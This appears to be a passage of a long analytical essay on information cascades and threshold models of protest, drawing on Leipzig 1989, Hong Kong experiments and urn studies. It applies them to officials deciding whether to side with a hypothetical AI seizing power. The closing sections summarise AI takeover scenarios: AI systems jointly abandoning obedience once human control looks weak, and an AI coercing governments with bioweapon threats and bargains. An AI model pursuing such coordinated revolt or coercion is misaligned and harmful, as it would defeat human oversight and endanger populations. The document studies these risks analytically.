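Punishment is probably the most important element missing from the laboratory experiments. Participants in the standard urn game had no ministry or AI to fear, and the penalties in Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler's experiment were only monetary. Experiments on whether longer cascades are harder to break have the same limitation, but a field experiment with potential protesters in Hong Kong involved a real risk of arrest. Laboratory experiments show that people will follow others solely for the information their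 choices provide, but they can't show how much of the conformity in a ministry where people are afraid would be due to information.

Political choices also involve values. In *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) found that social learning determined people's choices in a task with an objectively correct solution, while their own preferences guided them in a subjective task. Whether the AI will win has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether it ought to win is a question of values. The official may conclude from her colleagues' behavior that resistance will fail without concluding that it is wrong. She may then join the AI reluctantly or refuse on principle.

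## Protest in East Germany and Hong Kong

Supporters of both theories have cited the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which helped bring down East Germany's communist government in 1989, as an example. The marchers risked arrest or worse, so they had far more at stake than people in a laboratory guessing which urn a ball came from. But researchers questioned them only after the protests had succeeded. In 2016, the day before a protest march in Hong Kong, economists changed students' beliefs about how many people would attend. They found that students who came to expect a larger turnout were less likely to go.

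### The Monday demonstrations

East Germans had reason to think protest was dangerous. In June 1953, 500,000 people joined a revolt that the regime put down by force (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). Lohmann's earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, gives the official death toll as 25 but cites archive material suggesting that hundreds may have died. East Germany then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years.

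The Leipzig protests grew out of the prayers for peace that a small congregation had held at St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s. Around 1,200 people gathered at the church on September 4, 1989, with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). Lohmann counts demonstrations on thirteen Mondays in a row, from September 25 to December 18. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

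East Berlin had the largest single demonstration that autumn, but Leipzig had the highest turnout, both in total and as a share of its residents. Including later revivals, Leipzig had 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. East Germany ceased to exist on October 3, 1990, when its states joined West Germany.

### Kuran's hidden opposition

Kuran published his model of revolution in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a few months before the marches began. He wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people with everything to lose. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

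Kuran's explanation is preference falsification. Each person has a private preference x, which runs from 0 for someone who fully agrees with the government to 1 for someone who fully agrees with the opposition. In public, she must side with one or the other. She cares about her reputation, because each camp rewards its supporters, and does so more generously the larger it is. She also cares about her integrity, and suffers if her public position is far from her private one. If she expects a share S of the population to side with the opposition, she will do so too when

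F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

where F and f are the reputational rewards from the opposition and the government, and N is the value of integrity. She disregards which side would govern better, because one person's stand has almost no effect on who governs. Others' choices therefore matter to her only by changing her rewards and costs.

To get a threshold from this, suppose each camp gives its supporters 1 unit of approval and protection, plus 5 times its share of the population. Suppose also that N(x) is 4x, so that complete honesty is worth 4. The rule then becomes

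S > 0.9 − 0.8x.

Her threshold is 90% if she fully agrees with the government, 50% if she is exactly in the middle and 10% if she fully agrees with the opposition. Suppose a town has 100 people.

| Private preference (x) | Number of people | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 74% |

Suppose 80 of 100 people privately prefer the opposition. If everyone expects silence, all 100 publicly support the government. If a rumor convinces them that 15 people will speak out, 20 do, then 50, then 80 and finally all 100, including the 20 who privately prefer the government and now hide that preference.

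Greater discontent wouldn't start a revolution in this town, because even if all 100 people fully agreed with the opposition, each would still wait for ten others. But if the opposition could offer its supporters 2 more units of reward, perhaps with money from abroad, every threshold would fall by 20 percentage points. The 50 people most hostile to the government would then speak out without waiting for anyone, and the rest would follow.

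Kuran also proposes a measure of revolutionary potential. It is how much the opposition's share would grow in a revolution, minus how much its expected share must rise to start one. In one of his examples, people must expect the opposition to have 50% support before it can grow to 80%, so the potential is 0.3. In another, an expected share of 20% is enough for everyone to join the opposition, so the potential is 0.8. In the town of 100 it is 0.9, although an outsider would see unanimous support for the government.

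Integrity explains why people don't all switch at once. Without it, everyone in the town would have a threshold of 50%. The economist Gordon Tullock had proposed a model of revolution that leaves out integrity, and Kuran objects that some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Klein and Marx later explored the idea in simulations in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* (2017) and found that people in societies with low mobility systematically underestimate the potential for political change.

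### Fitting thresholds to the turnout

*Individual Thresholds and Social Diffusion* (Braun, 1995) shows that simple distributions of thresholds correspond to well-known hypotheses about how innovations spread, and illustrates this with data on participation in the Leipzig protests of autumn 1989.

The equation that Young uses for threshold models shows how such a correspondence can arise. Suppose the share of people with thresholds of p or less is F(p) = p + a·p(1 − p), where a is between 0 and 1, so that low thresholds are somewhat more common than high ones. The rate of joining is then

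dp/dt = λ[F(p) − p] = λa·p(1 − p),

which produces the familiar S-shaped curve of slow growth, rapid growth and leveling off.

Simple contagion produces the same curve even if nobody has a threshold, so a good fit to the Leipzig turnout shows only that thresholds could have produced it. Granovetter's equation also cannot explain why turnout fell after November 6 if thresholds are fixed and the crowd starts from zero. For turnout to fall, something must have changed people's thresholds.

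### Turnout as evidence about the regime

*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* takes its central term from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In Lohmann's account, people had private information about how bad the regime was, and they revealed part of it by marching at some risk. Once this information was public, the regime was no longer viable.

Lohmann argues that a march's political effect depends on how its size compares with what people expected. Suppose a town has 100 committed opponents of the regime, who always march, and 900 moderates, who march only if the authorities have mistreated them. A tolerable regime mistreats 10% of the moderates and a rotten one mistreats 30%, so people should expect 190 marchers if the regime is tolerable and 370 if it is rotten. A march of 370 is therefore strong evidence that the regime is rotten. But in a town with 300 committed opponents and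 700 moderates, people should expect 370 marchers if the regime is tolerable and 510 if it is rotten, so a march of 370 is evidence that the regime is tolerable.

The example also shows why protest by moderates is more informative than protest by extremists. Committed opponents march under either kind of regime, so their presence isn't evidence of which kind it is. A moderate is three times as likely to march if the regime is rotten. Similarly, an official watching her colleagues side with the AI would learn more from one known skeptic doing so than from ten people who had always admired it.

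On this account, a small march can change many minds if nobody expected it, and a movement can collapse even after a huge one. The account also explains why the Leipzig demonstrations slowly died out. The first large marches had already shown what people thought of the regime, so later marches revealed less.

Lohmann's cascade, unlike the 1992 kind, keeps revealing information after it starts. One reason is that many thousands of people in Leipzig decided each Monday before they could see that week's crowd, so they could not simply copy one another. Banerjee thought a society could gain by hiding early choices for much the same reason. Another reason is that turnout can take any value, whereas a single choice to join or refuse hides how strong a person's evidence is.

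### Why anyone would march

If one marcher in 300,000 makes no difference, a person who cares only about the outcome should stay home and let others take the risk. The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two co-authors argued in a book on the Leipzig protests that people march anyway because they overestimate their influence.

Lohmann replied with a small model in which people march without any such mistake. Ten people can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each knows only her own cost of revolting, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Her participation decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other nine revolt, so she revolts if the chance of that exceeds her cost.

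This game has three equilibria. In one, nobody revolts. In another, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6%, so success is very unlikely. In the third, the probability is 28%, and the revolt succeeds about 57% of the time. If people overestimate their influence by a tenth, the 28% rises to 30%, but the 3.6% falls to 3.2%. So people don't need to overestimate their influence to protest, and overestimating it doesn't always encourage them. But Lohmann admits that such models have trouble explaining why thousands or even millions of people turn out.

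Opp's evidence came from surveys he and his colleagues conducted in November and December 1990 with a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents, along with 209 members of opposition groups. Many said they had believed their participation would make a difference. Lohmann pointed out that this belief might have been accurate. She also noted that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and she doubted that they would have given the same answers if it had failed.

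In his reply, Opp maintained that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. He added that survey data reveal far more about the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input. Lohmann's example does include no measurements of what happened in Leipzig. But Opp can't show that people overestimated their chances without knowing what the chances were, and that is hard to infer from a single successful revolution.

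The surveys are also a problem for Kuran's model, in which people disregard their influence on the outcome. Many Leipzigers said this influence had mattered to them. If hindsight didn't distort their answers too much, reputation and integrity can't be the whole explanation.

### What could separate the two accounts

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, treats Kuran and Lohmann as using the same threshold idea, since both stress how little information people have in an authoritarian state. Klein and Marx likewise group Lohmann's model with those in which people know their own opinion of the regime but not other people's. That grouping fits Lohmann's account only partly, because she also says the marches revealed what the regime was like.

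In Kuran's account, many of the people who stayed at home already disliked the government, and the marches changed only what they dared to say. In Lohmann's account, unexpectedly large marches lowered their private opinion of the government. Weekly anonymous polls could have shown which happened. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig did conduct anonymous polls, usually with more than 1,000 people, but the samples were not representative by Western standards.

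Kuran's and Lohmann's models also differ on what happens once everyone expects a large march. In Kuran's model, full participation can be a stable equilibrium because each marcher is rewarded for siding with the majority. In Lohmann's, a march that everyone expects reveals little, so people should lose interest. The slow decline of the Leipzig marches therefore seems to favor Lohmann's model. But the government was also collapsing, which changed the rewards and risks of marching, so Kuran's model could explain the decline too.

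The growth of the protests is even harder to interpret. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* notes that marches in Hungary that spring and the opposition's election victory in Poland that summer also encouraged East Germans. Opp favored a third explanation, that people who wanted to protest in Leipzig could coordinate without an organizer because they knew where and when to find one another.

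### An experiment before a march

Most recent models of protest assume that people are more willing to take part if they expect others to do so, which economists call strategic complementarity. If higher expected turnout instead makes people less willing to take part, economists call it strategic substitutability. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested the assumption of complementarity on the march that Hong Kong's democracy movement then held every July 1.

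A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many other survey participants they thought would say yes. Students earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% said they would go or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own guesses. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. 1,234 Hong Kong students completed all three surveys.

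The information shifted students' expectations in the direction it should have. Compared with similar students who didn't receive the figure, those who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Attendance moved in the opposite direction in both groups.

| Original guess about others' plans | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
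|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Overall, students were about half a percentage point less likely to march for each additional percentage point of turnout they expected among the other students.

Only 37 of the students marched, so the estimates depend on very few people. Just one of the 113 high guessers who weren't told the figure marched. If three had, the effect in that group would have been 4.6 points instead of 6.4. The effect among low guessers was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Still, the two groups were separate tests, and their effects went in opposite directions, as substitutability predicts. Cantoni and colleagues also got similar levels of significance when they compared their estimates with those from 10,000 simulated random assignments.

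The study also relied on students to report truthfully whether they had marched. To see whether fear affected their answers, the researchers asked some of them directly about sensitive opinions. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Support for Hong Kong's independence did not differ significantly, at about 47% in direct answers and 52% with the list. But 22% supported violence in pursuit of political rights when asked directly, compared with about 39% with the list. Some students falsified their preferences about violence, but students probably had little reason to lie about a peaceful march.

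Some students may also have taken higher planned turnout as evidence that the movement was worth supporting, or felt safer in a larger crowd. Either effect would have made them more likely to march, so these possibilities strengthen the result, since other considerations must have outweighed any such effects.

### When numbers keep people away

One of three reasons Cantoni and colleagues suggest for why higher expected turnout might discourage people is that a march may need only a certain number of people to show that the movement is strong. Someone who expects enough others to come can then stay at home. Lohmann's ten-person game has the same property. If the tenth person expects each of the other nine to revolt with a probability of 22%, she has a 31% chance of deciding the outcome. If the probability is 50%, her chance falls to 7%. In Hong Kong, students who were more altruistic and more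 inclined to return favors were more likely to march, as one would expect if they saw marching as a contribution to a common cause.

Larger marches may also be more dangerous. The students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Suppose that, as a march grows, the probability of a crackdown rises from 10% to 50%, while the harm a crackdown would do to each marcher falls from 10 to 5. The expected harm to each marcher then rises from 1 to 2.5. If the probability of a crackdown is instead 90% whatever the size of the march, the expected harm falls from 9 to 4.5, and marching becomes safer as the march grows.

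Finally, people may march to show others who they are, and joining a small march shows greater commitment than joining a large one. Among the students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they thought had more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than the others. All three explanations are tentative, because the experiment changed only students' expectations, not their reasons for marching.

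The result doesn't refute Kuran's account of East Germany, because Hong Kong's government tolerated small protests and the march was part of a long-running movement. Cantoni and colleagues expect a large turnout to attract more people where all protest is illegal, as in much of Eastern Europe before 1989, or where a single uprising will either topple the government or be crushed. Leipzig in the autumn of 1989 falls somewhere between those conditions and Hong Kong's. Protest was still dangerous, but the demonstrations took place every week and the authorities allowed them to continue.

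The experiment changed participants' beliefs about fellow students in general, most of whom they presumably didn't know well. Cantoni and colleagues doubt that it changed what participants expected of their close friends, who may influence them differently. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a march (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2019). Students who attended because of the incentive were more likely to attend another march a year later. Their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed, so persuasion doesn't seem to explain why they came back.

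As more people join the AI's side, an official who controls its power supply may become more or less likely to join, depending on her reasons. If she wants the winning side's protection, each colleague who joins may make joining more appealing. If she believes in the AI's cause but joining is risky, she may leave the risk to others once enough of them have joined. Likewise, an official who opposes the AI may leave its power on because she expects a dozen other offices to cut theirs.

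A crowd can also affect people who oppose it. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* sets out two conflicting predictions. When the other side turns out in large numbers, social identity theories predict that activists will work harder for their own side, while bandwagon models predict that they will withdraw.

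## How easily each kind of cascade breaks

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch claimed in 1992 that informational cascades stay easy to break however many people join, whereas conformity that rests on sanctions or payoff externalities becomes harder to break as the group grows. The claim about informational cascades follows from their model, but it depends on people reasoning as the model assumes. The claim about sanctions and payoff externalities is true of some groups and badly wrong about others.

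### One piece of contrary news

Suppose again that each official's private signal is right 75% of the time. Once two colleagues have joined, an official whose own engineers send an unfavorable report still puts the odds on the AI at 1.4 to 1, and these odds are the same if a thousand colleagues have joined. Now a public report appears that the AI is losing. If such reports are right with probability a, the news divides her odds by a/(1 − a), so she will refuse if

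1.4 × (1 − a)/a < 1.

This requires a to be more than 1.4/2.4, or about 58.3%, so a public report with an accuracy of 59% is enough, although it is much less reliable than her own engineers. An official with a favorable private report will still join, at odds of almost 9 to 1. The officials' choices depend on their private signals again, so others can learn from those choices.

This is an example of Bikhchandani and colleagues' Result 3, that a public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break a long-lasting cascade. If private signals have accuracy p, the public signal needs an accuracy of (p + 1)/3, which is less than p whenever private signals are better than guesses. The first colleague's favorable signal and the official's unfavorable one cancel out, so the news only has to outweigh the second colleague's choice.

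A broken cascade may resume instead of reversing. After a 59% report against the AI, a cascade of refusal begins if the next two officials both refuse, but the old cascade resumes if the next one joins. Across the possible sequences, the crowd switches to refusal about 69% of the time if the AI is going to lose and about 8% of the time if it is going to win.

A cascade may break if people merely suspect that circumstances have changed. In another example in the 1992 paper, signals are right 90% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth person. This possibility lowers a follower's confidence in the crowd from 94% to just under 90%, so one contrary private signal is enough to change her decision. If the next two people both receive contrary signals, the cascade reverses. The probability of a reversal is at least 9.35%, nearly twice the probability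 that the right choice has changed. The official's signals are right only 75% of the time, so a 5% chance of change would not be enough for one contrary signal to change her decision. She would need to think there was more than about a 9.4% chance that the AI's fortunes had reversed since her colleagues chose.

### Repeated news

If public information keeps arriving, a crowd eventually settles on the right choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3, assuming that the chance of new information before each decision never falls below some positive minimum. The proof needs an unlimited number of people, so they also simulated lines of 1,000 people, in which each public or private signal was 75% accurate.

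| Average number of public signals per 1,000 people | Chance of being in the correct cascade at the thousandth person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

News can also strengthen a cascade. If a public report with an accuracy of 75% supports the AI after the cascade has begun, the odds rise from 4.2:1 to 12.6:1. A later report against the AI would then need an accuracy of more than 81% to make an official with an unfavorable signal refuse. An informational cascade can therefore grow stronger through public evidence, though not through additional followers. If an AI's successes were widely reported, its supporters might be much harder to dissuade than the basic model suggests.

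Result 2 of the 1992 paper shows that a public signal released before the first decision can leave some people worse off. In the example that proves it, private signals can be low, middling or high, and adopting is barely worthwhile for a first person with a middling signal. An unfavorable public signal makes her reject, even if the public signal is right only 51% of the time. Others then can't tell from her rejection whether her own signal was low or middling. The second person's expected gain falls by about a quarter, from 0.0425 to 0.0311, even though she also sees the public signal. News released after a cascade has begun can't do this kind of harm, because choices no longer reveal anything about private signals.

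### Some reversals

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate how fragile cascades are with a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None of them grew it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers decided it tasted worse. Oat bran became popular when early medical reports indicated that it lowered cholesterol, and the fad ended when a new study contradicted them. A later study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective.

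Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, although no controlled studies supported the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomies and others had three times that rate, and differences in medical opinion were the only explanation anyone could find. The operation later became less common.

None of these cases is a strict test of the theory. The New Mexico villagers had tasted the corn, which is much stronger evidence than the small hint that Result 3 requires. The tonsillectomy example shows that a fragile practice may last for decades if nobody produces the evidence against it. In Iowa, farmers waited an average of nine years between first hearing of hybrid corn and planting it, and the 1992 paper suggests this delay may have been a cascade of rejection. Officials could likewise stay on the AI's side for a long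 time on weak evidence, especially if the AI controlled what they heard.

### When a threshold crowd unravels

Granovetter's basic model does not cover people leaving a riot, although he mentions that departures can set off further departures in a "reverse bandwagon". To test the claim that payoff externalities harden conformity, we can assume that people leave at the same thresholds at which they joined. The results below depend on this added assumption and are not Granovetter's.

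In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all 100 riot. Suppose the police arrest the person with threshold 50. The remaining 99 rioters each see 98 others, so the person with threshold 99 goes home. The person with threshold 98 now sees only 97 others and leaves too. This continues until 50 rioters remain, with thresholds from 0 to 49. If the police instead arrest the instigator, whose threshold is 0, the same process continues until everybody else has gone home.

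This crowd has become no harder to break up, even though everyone has joined and payoff externalities hold it together. The last person to join has exactly as much company as she needs, so she leaves if anyone else does. Each departure then leaves another person with too little company to stay, and the crowd keeps shrinking.

A crowd with normally distributed thresholds behaves very differently. Suppose the standard deviation is 12.2, Granovetter's critical value, and the average threshold slowly changes. The table shows how many of 100 people take part, depending on whether nobody or everybody is taking part at the start.

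| Average threshold | Starting with nobody | Starting with everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 100 |
| 26 | 3 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 74 | 0 | 97 |
| 76 | 0 | 0 |

The crowd forms when the average threshold falls to about 25, but it dissolves only when the average rises to about 75. The second figure follows from the first by symmetry, because staying out encourages others to stay out just as taking part encourages others to take part. Between these values, either almost everybody or almost nobody takes part, depending on the crowd's history.

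A government that allowed such a crowd to form could not disperse it merely by restoring the conditions that had kept people at home. It would have to make the average person far more reluctant to take part than they were under those conditions. It would also see little sign of progress, since 97 people would still be taking part when the average threshold reached 74, just before the crowd collapsed.

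When everyone has the same threshold, conformity becomes harder to break as more people join. Suppose each official will cooperate with the AI only if at least two fifths of her colleagues do. If half of the officials are cooperating, only a tenth of all the officials can stop before the rest start to follow, but if everyone is cooperating, three fifths can. In a group with mixed thresholds, the later joiners have higher thresholds and may leave as soon as a few others do.

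A cascade's actual durability also depends on whether people leave at the same thresholds at which they joined. An official who has openly helped the AI may expect the ministry to punish her even if she comes back, so she may stay with fewer fellow supporters than she needed to join. Suppose each of Granovetter's 100 rioters stays until the number of others falls more than ten below the threshold at which he joined. The crowd then survives the loss of any ten people, whereas without that margin it began to unravel after losing one. An amnesty that made leaving safer than joining had been would have the opposite effect.

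### Followers who count heads

Result 3 assumes that followers know how little evidence the crowd's choices contain. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin examine what happens when followers don't know this. Their naïve followers treat each person's choice as if it reflected only that person's own information. They overlook that people in the middle of the line were also copying those at the front, so they count the earliest signals many times.

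This mistake matters even when choices are finely graded and rational people would learn the truth. Suppose each official announces her odds that the AI will win and treats every earlier announcement as independent evidence. The first two officials receive favorable private reports, and the next four receive unfavorable ones. Each report is 75% accurate.

| Official | Private report | Odds she announces on the AI | Odds from all the reports so far |
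|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favorable | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | Favorable | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | Unfavorable | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | Unfavorable | 81 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | Unfavorable | 6,561 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 | Unfavorable | 43 million to 1 | 1 to 9 |

The sixth official is almost certain that the AI will win, even though the reports taken together suggest it will probably lose. From the third official on, the weight of the first report doubles with each announcement. Eyster and Rabin find that naïve followers become fully confident even when they are wrong, and that seeing other people's choices can leave these followers worse off on average.

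If officials can only join or refuse, naïve reasoning makes an informational cascade harder to break as more of them join, the same effect predicted for sanctions in the 1992 paper. After two colleagues have joined, a naïve official whose own report is unfavorable will refuse only if a public report against the AI is more than 75% accurate. The required accuracy rises to 98.8% after five have joined and 99.995% after ten. For an official who reasons correctly, it is 58.3% in all three cases.

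Most people are probably not this naïve. In the urn experiments, the average participant gave others' choices too little weight, or at least not far too much. But a larger crowd can influence people more than it should even if they don't count every follower as independent.

### Long cascades in the laboratory

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are Longer Cascades More Stable?*, found that they are. In data from cascade games run in different laboratories, participants were more willing to follow the crowd the bigger it was, even though the extra followers should have provided no new information. The pattern held across different parameters and sets of choices, even in games where the theory predicted the reverse.

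In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report that cascades collapse soon after they form. Earlier urn experiments usually had only about six people per round, which left little time for a cascade to break. Goeree and colleagues had students in California guess, in lines of 20 or 40, which urn a ball came from. Each ball indicated the correct urn either five times in nine or two times in three. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. The researchers counted a cascade as formed once one urn led by two guesses.

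| Accuracy of a ball | People in line | Rounds | Rounds with an unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades per round | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 2/3 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Under the 1992 model, practically every round should have produced one cascade that lasted to the end, but only 25 of the 322 rounds did. The other cascades ended because somebody guessed against the crowd, without any public news arriving. Of the people who guessed against the crowd, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted the crowd's guess.

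However, cascades broke much less often when the signals were more accurate. In one additional session with 20 people and balls that were right three times in four, cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 rounds. One reason may be that following the crowd was worth more. In this experiment, people with evenly balanced evidence followed their own ball 85% of the time. At that rate, a person who has just seen a lead of two and drawn a contrary ball can expect to gain about 7 cents by following the crowd if balls are right five times in nine, and about 33 cents if they are right three times in four. A participant who stands to gain only a few cents has little reason to avoid a mistake. The official would usually have far more than 33 cents at stake.

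Most cascades that broke were followed by another for the same urn. The next cascade was for the wrong urn in less than 6% of cases after a correct cascade broke, and for the right urn in just over 21% of cases after an incorrect one broke. Cascades therefore tended to correct themselves over time, though most breaks did not lead to a switch. An observer who saw an official defect from the AI's side would usually be wrong to conclude that its support was about to collapse.

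Goeree and colleagues explain these results with a model called quantal response equilibrium. People in the model make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more, and everyone allows for the others' mistakes. Since people with contrary signals are more likely to break a cascade, each person who doesn't break it provides a little more evidence that it is correct. This evidence accumulates, and beliefs in the model eventually converge to the truth.

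The size of this effect can be estimated from Anderson and Holt's experiment, in which each participant's ball indicated the right answer two times in three. According to Goeree and colleagues, participants went against a cascade slightly more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when it agreed. At rates of exactly 25% and 5%, a person follows a correct cascade 88.3% of the time and an incorrect one 81.7% of the time. Each further follower multiplies the odds that the crowd is right by about 1.08, so nine followers roughly double them. Someone who breaks the cascade reduces the odds by more than a third, which cancels the effect of nearly six followers.

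This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Cascades often break early, when following is barely worthwhile, but those that survive accumulate real evidence and become more stable. Goeree and colleagues also found that the longer a cascade had lasted, the less likely it was to collapse. Selection may explain part of this, since correct cascades last longer and fewer people in them draw contrary balls. In rounds with 40 people and the more accurate balls, correct cascades lasted an average of 8.3 guesses and incorrect ones 5.5.

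Followers may also stop gathering evidence. In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004), participants chose whether to pay a small price for a private signal. In theory, only the first person should buy one and everyone else should copy. Participants bought more signals than that, but fewer as a cascade went on. People without private evidence are harder to sway with weak news. An official with no report of her own is 81% sure that two colleagues who joined were right, so contrary news must be more than 81% accurate to make her refuse. If she had her own report against joining, the threshold would be 58.3%. Weaker news might still persuade her to ask her engineers.

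### The shocks that matter

Different shocks work in different ways, depending on why people are following.

| Shock | If people follow because joining is evidence | If people follow because joining changes the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| News that the side is losing | Can break the cascade even if it is weak | Works if the payoffs depend on who wins, or if people expect others to leave |
| Visible defections | Matter because of what the defectors may know | Matter because fewer people remain, whatever the defectors know |
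| A new penalty for joining | Works if it outweighs the small advantage of following | Works if it raises enough people's thresholds above current participation |
| Proof that many members privately dislike the side | May have no effect | May set off departures if people expect others to act on it |

Threshold crowds can collapse without any news about the merits of the choice because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their conclusion, people gain by switching if they expect everyone else to switch. In the earlier example of ten officials, nine of whom join the AI, all nine would leave if they came to expect that only three would stay. A credible public rumor could cause this even if it contained no information about who was winning. The same rumor wouldn't affect officials who care only about evidence, unless they thought the others were leaving because those others had learned something.

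The 1992 model implies that nobody should defect from an informational cascade, and it assumes that people ignore anyone who does. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, 84% of defectors had private evidence against the cascade, so followers would be wrong to ignore them. A defector would matter more if others knew that she was unusually well informed. In the official's case, someone whose private evidence contradicted the cascade would be right to leave if that evidence was more than 81% accurate.

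In a threshold cascade, the number of people who leave and the size of the remaining majority both matter. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, points out that a person who cares about her reputation may follow a large majority but defy a slight one. An official who joined the AI's side to avoid standing out might therefore leave when its majority shrank, even if most of her colleagues still supported the AI.

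New penalties can also break an informational cascade, because people in one are close to indifferent between joining and refusing. In the basic model, where being right is worth 1, a follower whose signal disagrees with the cascade expects to gain only 0.083 by joining, so a larger penalty for joining would make her refuse. But if joining the right side would save an official's life, 8% of that benefit is still a great deal, and a reprimand would probably not change her mind.

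The penalty or reward needed to break a threshold cascade depends on how thresholds are distributed. In the town of 100 used to illustrate Kuran's model, expecting 15 protesters was enough to bring everyone over to the opposition. To reverse this by rewarding its supporters, the government would have to raise everyone's threshold. Raising it by 30 percentage points would win back only the 20 people who had always privately preferred the government. Raising it by 39 points would win back those 20, then the next 30, and eventually the whole town. The 39-point increase would take almost 4 more units of reward per supporter, compared with the 6 that either camp offers when everyone is on its side.

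Revealing people's private preferences is most effective when they follow because they have misjudged what others prefer. Neill describes people who choose Pepsi over Coke because they see others drinking it and assume that everyone prefers it, when those others made the same assumption. Telling everyone what the majority prefers would remove their reason to conform.

If an official joined because she thought her colleagues knew who would win, learning that they dislike the AI may even make their decision to join it stronger evidence that it is winning. She would need to see their private reports to change her mind. If the cascade is wrong and signals are right 75% of the time, about three quarters of those reports should show that the AI is losing.

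People who conform out of fear may keep conforming even after they learn what others want. If a poll revealed that most officials wanted to leave the AI's side, an official who would leave only if half her colleagues did would still have to believe that half of them were about to leave.

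## Which mechanism would bring people to the side of an AI that seems to be winning

Nobody seems to have measured how people would behave in a struggle for control between an AI and human institutions. Writers on AI have imagined such struggles, and researchers have studied how AI systems sway people's judgments on other matters. Most of what follows is inferred by applying the two models to a situation nobody has observed.

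### Coups, bargains and conquistadors

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) imagines a tipping point in a world where AI systems run factories, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A system that rebelled alone would fail, because the others would stop it or report it. Rebelling makes sense only if the others will rebel too, so there are two equilibria, much as in a human revolt or coup. In one, every system obeys because it expects the rest to obey. In the other, humans have lost control and no system has reason to fear the others.

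A war or some other shock could move AI systems from obedience to revolt. Revolt could also build on itself if a few systems misbehave, making human control look weaker and leading more systems to join in. Christiano expected obedience to be less stable the easier a joint takeover would be, though he considered such outcomes plausible but not very likely. In his account, each rebellion both signals that human control is failing and helps cause that failure, so it combines an informational effect with a payoff externality.

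The fullest account of why people might change sides comes from a podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, in which Patel interviews the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman thinks an AI could win over governments and factions with threats and rewards. It might threaten a country with a biological weapon, or offer a country that lags in technology the means to catch up. A government that considered refusing would know that another might accept. Patel hoped no government would be foolish enough to make such a bargain. Shulman replied that the AI would have many arguments, and that it might give up little by treating its helpers well after a victory.

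Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were locals who resented it and rallied to a small but powerful band of newcomers. The Spanish gradually subjugated these allies as well.

Parts of such a story would matter to the official if they affected a term in her decision rule, q(n) · b(n) > c(n), where n is the share of people who have joined, q is the AI's chance of winning, b is her reward if it wins, and c is her expected loss from joining. How n affects these terms depends largely on whether the AI still needs people and whether the ministry can still punish those who join.

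### An AI that needs no human help

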